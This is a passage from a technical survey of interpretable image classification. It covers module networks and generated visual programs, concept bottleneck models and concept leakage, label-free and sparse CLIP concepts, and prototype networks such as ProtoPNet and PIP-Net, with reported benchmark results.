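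After further training on 30,000 questions about the new combinations, the readable modules reached 96.3% accuracy on those combinations and 96.9% on the old ones. The earlier modules' accuracy on the old combinations had fallen to 76.1% after the same training. The readable modules were thus much easier to correct without losing what they had already learned, but they were not much better on combinations they had not been trained on.

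Modules were easy to reuse on CLEVR because software generated the questions from programs. It combined a few standard operations and worded the result as a sentence, so the designers knew in advance which modules each question required. There are only 15 property values to find (eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials), and each appears in a huge number of training questions. With photographs, the parser misread "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" as asking whether people are likely. An ordinary image classifier gets no question, so someone has to provide the structure, as Segerie and Gédéon did by hand for their flower, unless networks can learn to reuse modules on their own.

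### When one module does another's job

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues checked whether modules do what their names suggest. They used NLVR2, a task in which a system sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. They supplied correct programs, so that any failure would lie in the modules. For "all the dogs are black", the program counts the output of find[dogs], counts what remains after filter[black], and compares the two numbers. In one example, the network correctly answered "false" even though find[dogs] had missed one of the dogs and was doing part of the filtering meant for filter[black].

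This can happen because training rewards only the final answer. If the counting module can see the image, it can learn to find the black dogs by itself, and then nothing pushes the earlier modules to do their own jobs. Subramanian and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They restricted the counting module to the probabilities that earlier modules had assigned to each region of the image. One version simply added these up, and another used fewer than 300 weights to discount overlapping regions.
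- They trained find and filter beforehand on pictures with labelled objects.
- They hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Language networks mix information between words, so the numbers for "llamas" in a sentence about eating llamas also carry "eating", and find[llamas] may look for llamas that are eating.

The modules were built on LXMERT, an opaque network. Their faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the regions each module selected matched regions that people had marked. The highest possible score was 0.89 because an object detector had already limited the choice of regions.

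| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | none |
| Counting module sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module discounts overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

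Accuracy is three points lower than LXMERT's, or about a tenth more errors, a loss that Subramanian and colleagues call minimal. Even with that loss, the modules reach only about half of the possible faithfulness. The best version scored 0.71 at finding dogs, which are common in the collection, but 0.05 at finding safety pins. These results don't show how much accuracy fully faithful modules would lose on photographs.

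They repeated the experiment with DROP, a set of questions about written passages. Extra training on what some modules should output made those modules more faithful and slightly raised the overall score, from 65.3 to 65.7. It also helped with new kinds of question. A model trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" scored 78.3 on minimums and "less than" with the extra training and 32.3 without it. But on NLVR2 the least faithful version tended to do best on unfamiliar programs, so faithful modules don't reliably generalise better.

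In another experiment on DROP, removing a module that could skip all the steps and take the answer straight from the text made the other modules more faithful but lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.8. Such a shortcut is tempting in any modular system because it handles cases the designers didn't anticipate.

### Programs that call large vision models

Since 2023, much of this work has replaced the parser with a language model and the small modules with large pretrained vision models. In VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, a language model reads the question and writes a Python program that calls these models as functions. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) treats the program as the explanation of the answer.

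VALOR, a successor described in *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025), gives the language model three functions to use in its programs. One finds objects by name, one estimates how far away a point is, and one answers a question about a cropped part of the image. To compare the heights of a sofa and a table, a program can find both, measure their heights in pixels, multiply each height by the object's distance, and divide one result by the other. The vision models were trained separately, so joint training could not change how the work was divided between them, as it did for the find and filter modules on NLVR2.

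The program is readable, but every model it calls is opaque. Marsili and Gkioxari show the object finder mistaking baseball caps for helmets, an error that reading the code would not reveal. The function that answers questions is GPT-5-mini, a general model that could handle the whole task alone. A program that passed it the whole image and the original question would be one line long and explain nothing. The shortcut module from DROP had the same problem. Sorting ImageNet photographs would encourage such a program, because the whole task is a single act of recognition.

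*pySpatial* (2026) describes generated programs as easy to inspect, debug and modify. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), however, argues that ordinary code often hides positions in variables and loops, so a reader loses track of where things are in the picture. Both seem right, since a reader can follow a program's logic without being able to picture the scene.

Marsili and Gkioxari compared VALOR with earlier systems and with general models that answer directly. Among the benchmarks, Omni3D-Bench covers sizes and distances in real scenes, RoboSpatial covers how objects fit together in space, and CountBenchQA covers counting objects.

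| System | Omni3D-Bench | RoboSpatial | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 17.8 | not reported | not reported |
| ViperGPT | 25.5 | not reported | not reported |
| VALOR | 44.0 | 69.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 35.0 | 57.9 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, answering directly | 34.6 | 60.9 | 88.6 |

The Omni3D-Bench scores come from 100 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about five points. VALOR's shortfall on counting is larger than that error would explain. VALOR's training also used other questions from the same collection, though not their answers. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, VALOR scored 64.4%, while GRIT, a small end-to-end model, scored 75.0%.

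Programs help most when the answer requires arithmetic. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested *Transductive Visual Programming* (TVP) on all 501 questions of Omni3D-Bench. TVP scored 33.3% overall, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on yes-or-no questions, by 65.3% to 60.0%, but TVP got 19.3% of measurements within 10% of the correct value, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o.

TVP also builds its own reusable parts. It collects programs that worked, looks for recurring steps, and turns them into a new function, such as one that computes the ratio of two objects' sizes. It accepts the function only if the old programs, rewritten to use it, still run and give acceptable answers. This is factorization in Flint's sense. In the end, 36.3% of TVP's programs used only these learned functions. An earlier system, VADAR, created its functions before solving any problems, and 94.2% of its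 programs still relied on basic functions.

The newest system, *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026), takes reuse further. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one program for a whole family of tasks, such as solving mazes, and revises it against labelled examples. The program is then frozen, so a person could review it before anyone uses it. A simple rule decides whether the program's answer is reliable enough to use. If it isn't, the opaque model answers instead.

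Across four collections with 2,960 test questions, this system averaged 76.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.0% when answering directly and 66.8% with tools. XSkill is a fairer comparison because it also learns from examples, though it stores what it learns as written advice for the model. It scored 71.7%. Liu and colleagues found that returning the program's answer directly worked better than letting the model decide how to use the same program. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the average rose from 43.4% with tools to 68.6% with this system.

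Adding readable programs to a strong opaque model made it more accurate on these tasks. But many of the tasks are puzzles and games with exact rules, which suit code as CLEVR suited modules. The 76.1% also includes questions that the opaque model answered because no program applied, and some programs call opaque models.

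## Concept bottleneck models: deciding through named concepts

Experts can often list what to look for when identifying something, as birdwatchers do. A concept bottleneck model builds such a list into the network. It scores the image on each named concept, then picks a class using only those scores.

The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used it to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple change to existing networks. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match labels that people had supplied. The model then consists of two mappings:

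ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of k concept scores, and ŷ is the prediction. The mapping g contains the whole backbone and stays opaque. The mapping f is much smaller. For birds, it is the usual weighted sum for each species, with named scores in place of unnamed features. A large positive weight between "wing is black" and "crow" means that a high score for black wings counts strongly towards crow. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two mappings:

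- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the class from the true concept values. The two meet only at test time.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and then f learns from the scores that g produces, mistakes included.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising class error + λ · concept error.

In joint training, λ sets how much weight concept prediction gets relative to class prediction. A very large λ gives a model close to the sequential one. With λ near zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concept" units can respond to anything that helps predict the class.

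A person can also correct a concept at test time. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, she can change the bone spur's score and have f recompute the arthritis severity, whereas in an ordinary network nobody would know which number to change.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the bird images in CUB-200. Radiologists had graded the knees for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 and rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird dataset has 112 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives accuracy for birds and root mean square error for knees, which is roughly how many grades a typical prediction is off by. Models in the same column share a backbone and training images.

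| Model | Knees: error in grades | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Same network, no concept training | 0.441 | 82.5% |

These networks are old, so the differences in accuracy between them matter more than the accuracies themselves. On knee X-rays, deciding through concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Knee X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the concept models were less accurate than the ordinary network, by 2.4 points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training. Another network, which learned the bird concepts as a side task but did not have to decide through them, reached 83.8%. Learning the concepts therefore helped, and the bottleneck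 models lost accuracy because they had to rely on the concepts alone.

Correcting two concepts to their true values reduced the error on knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. The independent models improved the most because their f had been trained on true concept values. On knees, f was a small three-layer network. Replacing it with a more readable weighted sum left accuracy about the same but made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

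In these tests, a program rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher supplied the corrections. It took them from the dataset's own labels, so they were never wrong. The bird labels describe species, not individual birds. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, Koh and colleagues marked every crow as having them. A full set of corrected concepts therefore probably comes close to identifying the species, which makes the gains on birds look larger than they would be in the field.

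The concepts also protected somewhat against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of scenery for training and a different kind for testing. On the new backgrounds, the ordinary network's accuracy was 37.3%, while the joint and independent models reached 51.8%. Many species share each concept, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training, and associating it with any one background helps a network less.

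### How a concept's score can carry the class

Each score in ĉ can take any value between no and yes, so it can carry information that the concept's name does not describe. This is called concept leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell gulls, ravens and crows apart using only the concept "wing is black", whose true value is 0 for gulls and 1 for ravens and crows. If the three species are equally common, the best possible accuracy from the true values is two thirds, because ravens and crows have the same value. But suppose joint training leads g to output ĉ = 0.05 for gulls, 0.75 for ravens and 0.95 for crows, and f computes the class scores as 0 for gull, 4ĉ − 1.6 for raven and 10ĉ − 6.7 for crow.

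| Bird | True value | Score ĉ | Gull | Raven | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0 | 0.05 | **0** | −1.4 | −6.2 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | **1.4** | 0.8 |
| Crow | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.2 | **2.8** |

The model is now right every time, and its concept accuracy is perfect because every score rounds to the correct value. Yet it distinguishes ravens from crows by something other than whether the wing is black, and a reader who sees only the label and the score cannot find out what. Correcting a concept score can also make the model wrong. If a person confirms that the raven's wing is black and sets ĉ to 1, the raven's score becomes 2.4 and the crow's becomes 3.3, so the model labels the raven a crow. Koh and colleagues saw a mild form of this on the knee X-rays, where correcting the concepts slightly increased the error when they had set λ too low.

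In this example, the true concept gives 0.92 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1.58 bits, enough to identify one of three species. The difference is the size of the leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines leakage by this kind of comparison. It separates extra information about the class from extra information about other concepts, as when a "black wing" score also reveals the shape of the bill.

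Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues detected leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by restricting the knee models to one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. The single concept unit must therefore have encoded much of the information about the grade, beyond the concept it was named for. Independent and sequential models had about the same errors as predictions from the true concept values.

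Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. They caution that the mapping methods may be the cause. The labels are another likely cause. If all birds of a species are labelled with the same leg colour, a network can infer that colour from any part of the bird that identifies the species.

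Separate training does not stop the scores from carrying extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer to both was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even using only its two scores. The true concept values, being the same for every image, would have given 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. A score reflects how much an image looks like a 4, which differs between a 9 and a 0 though neither is a 4.

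In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Predicting from the true values of those two gives an AUC of 0.875, because the answer is certain when they agree and equally likely to be yes or no when they don't. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third fact. Leakage persisted when Mahinpei and colleagues gave the missing fact an unlabelled unit of its own, and when they used a training method that removes correlations between concepts.

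One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This removes the information carried by intermediate values but can't guarantee that the scores represent the concepts they are named after. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), unrounded scores for deliberately uninformative concepts gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats rounded models as free of leakage by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Ten such concepts can sort images into 1,024 groups.

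Independent training protects against leakage in a different way, since f is never trained on unrounded scores and so can't learn to exploit them. On birds, its accuracy gap was 6.5 points, compared with 2.4 for joint training. Leakage probably accounts for some of that difference, because Koh and colleagues used a λ of only 0.01 for joint training on birds.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage is common but argues that some of it is benign. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete. If a list of animal concepts omits "scales", a model that blocks all other information will do badly on reptiles. On CUB-200, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy when Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to answer correctly even after someone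 sets every concept to its true value. Leaked information can then fill the gaps without making the model less accurate when someone corrects its concepts.

This is a sensible standard for a doctor who wants accurate predictions and useful corrections. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know how the model decides, because part of the reason for each answer is unnamed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But the named values in a leak-free model do account for its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

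### Concept lists from language models

Labelling 112 concepts by hand for 200 species takes a lot of work, and ImageNet's 1,000 categories would take far more. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with two existing models, GPT-3 and CLIP. GPT-3, a language model, listed the important features of each category, the things usually seen around it, and the broader groups it belongs to. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and captions, turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are similar if the text fits the picture.

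Oikarinen and colleagues first cleaned up GPT-3's list. They deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP rarely found in the training images. They also deleted concepts too close to a category's name, since "it looks like a lemon" doesn't explain why something is a lemon. Then they added a layer to an ordinary trained backbone and trained the layer to compute a weighted sum for each concept that rose and fell with CLIP's score for that concept. They dropped any concept whose sum matched CLIP's scores poorly. Finally, they trained f with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per category.

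The ImageNet version has 4,505 concepts. The table compares it with two other models that use the same ResNet-50 backbone.

| Final step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All unnamed features | 76.13% |
| 25–35 unnamed features per category | 74.35% |
| 25–35 named concepts per category | 71.95% |

Accuracy falls by 4.2 points in total: 1.8 from using fewer features and 2.4 from replacing them with named concepts. On Places365, a collection of scene images, the model scored 43.68% with named concepts and 38.46% with the same number of unnamed features, while the full network scored 48.56%. On CUB-200, the model scored 74.31% without using the human concept labels, compared with 76.70% for the ordinary network it was built on.

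However, the concept values used in training came from CLIP rather than human labels, so the names are only as reliable as CLIP, which is also opaque. Some of the concepts that came from GPT-3, such as "loud music", cannot be shown in a photograph.

Other systems used many more concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) describes LaBo, for which GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each category. LaBo fits a single layer of weights on top of a frozen CLIP. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (2025), LaBo is accurate but uses up to 10,000 concepts on ImageNet, which makes its decisions hard to explain.

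### Random words and random concepts

A classifier that becomes more accurate when given descriptions may not be using their meaning. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* with CLIP, which can classify pictures without further training by comparing each one with texts such as "A photo of a waffle." Earlier researchers had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and averaging the results over several descriptions. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters, and called this version WaffleCLIP.

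| Text added to the category name | ImageNet | Average of eight collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.01% | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 63.12% | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 63.31% | 58.57% |

The gain seems to come mostly from averaging over many slightly different texts. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description instead of the average, though a meaningful description should have helped most in that case. Meaning still helped somewhat, since adding a broad category such as "food" or "bird" raised average accuracy with random texts to 59.47%.

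The WaffleCLIP experiment shows that higher accuracy is poor evidence that a model uses a description's meaning. It does not show that the concepts in a label-free model are meaningless, because WaffleCLIP is not a bottleneck model. It keeps the category's name in every text, so it never classifies from the descriptions alone.

The same doubt applies to bottleneck models directly. Researchers working on a system called LM4CV found that randomly chosen concepts came close to carefully chosen ones once there were enough of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved why this can happen. Take a backbone with only two features, z₁ and z₂, and form two arbitrary mixtures:

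a = z₁ + 2z₂

b = 3z₁ − z₂

Someone could label a "striped" and b "furry". The final step can still recover the original features exactly, since z₁ = (a + 2b)/7 and z₂ = (3a − b)/7, so any weighted sum of the features is also a weighted sum of "striped" and "furry". The model is therefore exactly as accurate as before, even though its explanations are meaningless.

The theorem extends this to k random mixtures of d features. If w is the list of weights in a classifier built directly on the features, the average squared error in reproducing its score is at most

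λₘₐₓ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d, and zero when k is at least d. Here λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and is unrelated to the λ of joint training. The limit falls steadily as concepts are added. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 4,505 random concepts would be more than enough to reproduce any weighted sum of them. A layer that wide is not a bottleneck. What restricts the label-free model is the small number of weights per category, and LaBo lacks even that restriction.

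### Capping the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts, or NEC. This is the average number of concepts that each class uses:

NEC = (non-zero weights in the final step) / (number of classes)

At an NEC of 5, an ImageNet classifier has 5,000 non-zero weights in its final step, however many concepts there are to choose from. The label-free model's NEC is between 25 and 35. A low cap leaves a reader fewer weights to check. It also makes random mixtures hard to undo, because that generally requires combining many of them. Some classifiers that use unnamed features also have a limit of five.

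Srivastava and colleagues' own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector. GPT-style prompts again supply the list of concepts, but the detector must then find each one in the image and draw a box around it. Concepts it never finds, such as "loud music", drop out of the list. They also train on the contents of single boxes, which encourages the network to recognise a concept from the right part of the picture.

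At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM was between 4.27 and 51.09 points more accurate than earlier concept models across five collections. Its smallest lead fell to 0.45 points when accuracy was averaged over several values of NEC. This fits the theorem, since models with poor concepts can catch up when they are allowed to use more of them. Published accuracies at high NECs are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the concepts.

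A low NEC does not rule out leakage, though, because even a single unit can encode the class, as in the knee models. VLG-CBM's labels can also cause leakage in a new way. For each training image, the detector checks only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "long tail" is listed for one animal but not for another, every picture of the second animal is labeled as lacking a long tail, even if one is visible. The unit can then partly learn which animals had "long tail" on their lists.

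### Hierarchical concept pursuit

A flat list of concepts allows explanations that make no sense together, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for the same cat. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange the concepts in a tree to prevent this. For ImageNet, they use WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. They average CLIP's output over the training images of each class, and then average the classes to represent each broader category. Their concepts are the differences between a category and the one above it, so that a cat becomes

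cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

To explain a new image, the method starts at the top of the tree and adds one difference at a time, choosing each from the branches below the last choice. It keeps several candidate paths so one early mistake doesn't ruin the result. The path that best reproduces CLIP's output for the image becomes the explanation, and a weighted sum of its steps gives the class.

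Nguyen and colleagues measured how many of the selected concepts lay on the correct path and how much of that path the method found. The method did better on both measures than other readable methods, on ImageNet and two smaller collections. With only a few training images per class, it was also the most accurate of the readable methods on ImageNet. They describe its accuracy elsewhere only as competitive, so it may have lost some accuracy there.

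The explanations are tidy but not very informative. A path from "animal" through "mammal" to "cat" ends with the answer itself, which Oikarinen and colleagues deleted from their concept lists. The path shows how the model classified the picture at each level of detail, but not what in the picture led to those classifications. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference between "polar bear" and "bear" might represent white fur, but it is a difference between averages of whole photographs, so it could just as well include snow. CLIP, which does all the image processing, also remains opaque.

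### Sparse CLIP

Another approach is to find the concepts inside CLIP instead of starting from a list. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) does this after CLIP is trained, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's output using a large set of features. Only a few features are active for any image, a property called activation sparsity. A second model then names each feature based on the images that activate it most.

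In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built activation sparsity into CLIP from the start of training. They made two changes to its final layer, replacing negative values with zero and widening the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. Widening the output alone left every feature active and didn't improve accuracy, while zeroing negative values alone made the model worse.

They trained two sparse versions and an ordinary one on the same 2.2 billion pairs of images and texts. The sparse versions differ in a setting that controls how many features are active. All the accuracies below come from comparing images with texts, without further training.

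| Measure | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of ImageNet and five related tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six specialised collections | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Active features per ImageNet image | 768 | 469 | 344 |

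Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can be interpretable without performing worse. Their average classification results support this, although both sparse models lose about a point on ImageNet. The sparse models lose more when matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several things. The wider layer adds 14% to the weights of the image network, and they leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra weights.

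The evidence that the features are readable is weaker. Qin and colleagues measured readability with Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. The sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for two existing autoencoders and 0.485 for the image collection as a whole. The researchers computed similarity with the original, opaque CLIP, without any human judges. A feature can also score well if its images look alike for a reason that nobody can name.

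To name the features, Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text side of the model and noted which ones activated each feature most. One feature responded to David Beckham, both in words and in pictures. Earlier in training, it had responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling. Another responded to both dog roses and rose hips. The sparsity is built into the model, but the names are assigned after training, and their accuracy depends on how well each word fits everything that activates the feature.

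In principle, a reader could split the score for "cat" into contributions from the features that the picture and the word share. But each picture activates several hundred features, which is probably more than a person can weigh at once and many times the five per class at which Srivastava and colleagues compare models. The layers that turn pixels into those features are also as hard to interpret as those in any other CLIP model.

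## Prototype networks and five-feature classifiers: few parts per class

A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions on scores for named concepts, but those scores can also carry other information. Instead of using words, some readable classifiers show people pictures of the parts that counted towards a class, or use so few parts per class that a person can look at all of them.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, the best-known classifier that gives pictures as explanations. Its creators include Cynthia Rudin, whose case for simple models Flint disputes.

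### How ProtoPNet compares patches

ProtoPNet identifies a bird by comparing patches of its picture with patches of training pictures. Each stored patch is a prototype, such as the head of one particular clay-coloured sparrow. Every species in CUB-200 has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. A new picture goes through four steps:

1. The backbone turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell.
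2. For each prototype, the network measures the distance between the prototype's own list of numbers and the list in every cell, and converts each distance into a similarity score.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores, which belongs to the patch that most resembles the prototype.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The similarity score is

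similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6 and an exact match gives 9.2, so only close matches count for much. For one picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. A reader can look at each pair of patches side by side.

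Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. First, they train the backbone and the prototypes together, penalising wrong answers and rewarding the network when a picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of any other. Next, they replace each prototype with the nearest patch from the training pictures of its species, so that every prototype is a real piece of a photograph. They proved that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the top species leads by enough. In the last stage, they adjust the weights of the final sum. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, and training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is a crow because it doesn't look like a gull".

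Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that used the same backbones and the same training pictures, cropped to the bird.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet gained accuracy with the two VGG backbones and lost 0.3 to 3.5 points with the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones gave 84.8% accuracy, but a reader has 6,000 prototypes to consider instead of 2,000. These results are mainly of historical interest now that an ordinary ResNet-50 has reached 86.6% on cropped birds.

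ProtoPNet also doesn't share prototypes between classes. If two species have the same yellow wing stripe, each needs its own stripe prototype, and training penalises the network when one species' prototype responds to images of the other. This discourages prototypes for shared, general parts, which would be the easiest to describe.

### Patches that only the network finds similar

An explanation of this kind helps only if patches with similar numbers also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that patches with similar numbers can look different to people, and that patches that look alike can have different numbers.

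Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for patches that a ProtoPNet treats as similar but people don't. They took pictures of birds that the network had classified correctly and changed the brightness of some pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice, so that a prototype would match the wrong part of the picture. In one example, the network matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head, and still classified the species correctly. In a test on 200 pictures, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

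Calculated noise fools neural networks of nearly every kind, so this is weak evidence about how ProtoPNet handles ordinary photographs. The other experiment is more worrying because it used only ordinary JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone. People can barely see the difference, but the network learned to use it to identify species. Its accuracy was 80–82% on test pictures when the same species were compressed, and 45–50% on the original test pictures. The explanations still matched heads to heads and did not show that compression mattered. Something similar could happen by accident if two hospitals with different scanners supplied pictures of different diseases.

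Hoffmann and colleagues also tried remedies. Training on pictures with calculated noise cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. To reduce the compression problem, they compressed a random half of the pictures during training. This made the similarity scores much steadier, though not completely steady, and lowered accuracy on the original pictures by at most two points. But this remedy works only for flaws that someone has already thought of.

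Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism but disagree about how to respond. One option is to explain the prototypes further, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already done for ProtoPNet. This adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed to be interpretable by design. Another option is to separate the possible reasons for a match. According to *OPAL* (2026), a successor called LucidPPN tries to separate features such as colour and shape, but it depends on an outside model to find the parts. Others have given up on prototypes. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, call the interpretability of prototype models deceptive because nothing forces the models' measure of similarity to match a person's.

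### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) kept the prototypes but changed how the network learns them. They suspected that the mismatch arises because earlier models learn similarity only from class labels. In their example, two children in a drawing are happy if the drawing contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only on whether the children are happy can learn a single prototype for the sun and the dog, although they look nothing alike.

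PIP-Net therefore starts learning its prototypes without any class labels. Nauta and colleagues alter each picture in two different ways that leave it looking much the same to a person. For each patch, the backbone gives a list of probabilities, one per prototype, and training rewards it for assigning both versions of the patch to the same prototype. The penalty for a patch is

−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the two lists and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose there are only two prototypes. If both versions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is −log(0.82), or about 0.2. If the second version gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, it is −log(0.18), or about 1.7. The backbone could reach zero by assigning every patch in every picture to one prototype, so a further penalty requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of pictures.

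Nauta and colleagues then train the whole network on class labels. Each prototype gets a presence score between 0 and 1, which is its highest probability in any patch. A class score is a weighted sum of presence scores. The weights are never negative, so a person can read the result as a scoring sheet on which finding a part can only add points. Unlike in ProtoPNet, a prototype can count towards several classes.

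The scoring sheet also allows PIP-Net to abstain. An ordinary classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so it can assign a class with high confidence even when a picture shows something absent from its training data. PIP-Net leaves its scores unconverted, so a picture that contains none of the prototypes scores near zero for every class, which the user can take as a sign that it shows something unfamiliar. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog. They set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet pictures, and these also accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures.

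Purity measures whether prototypes match parts that people recognise. It is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled body part.

| Model | Accuracy on CUB-200 | Prototypes in total | Prototypes in one decision | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
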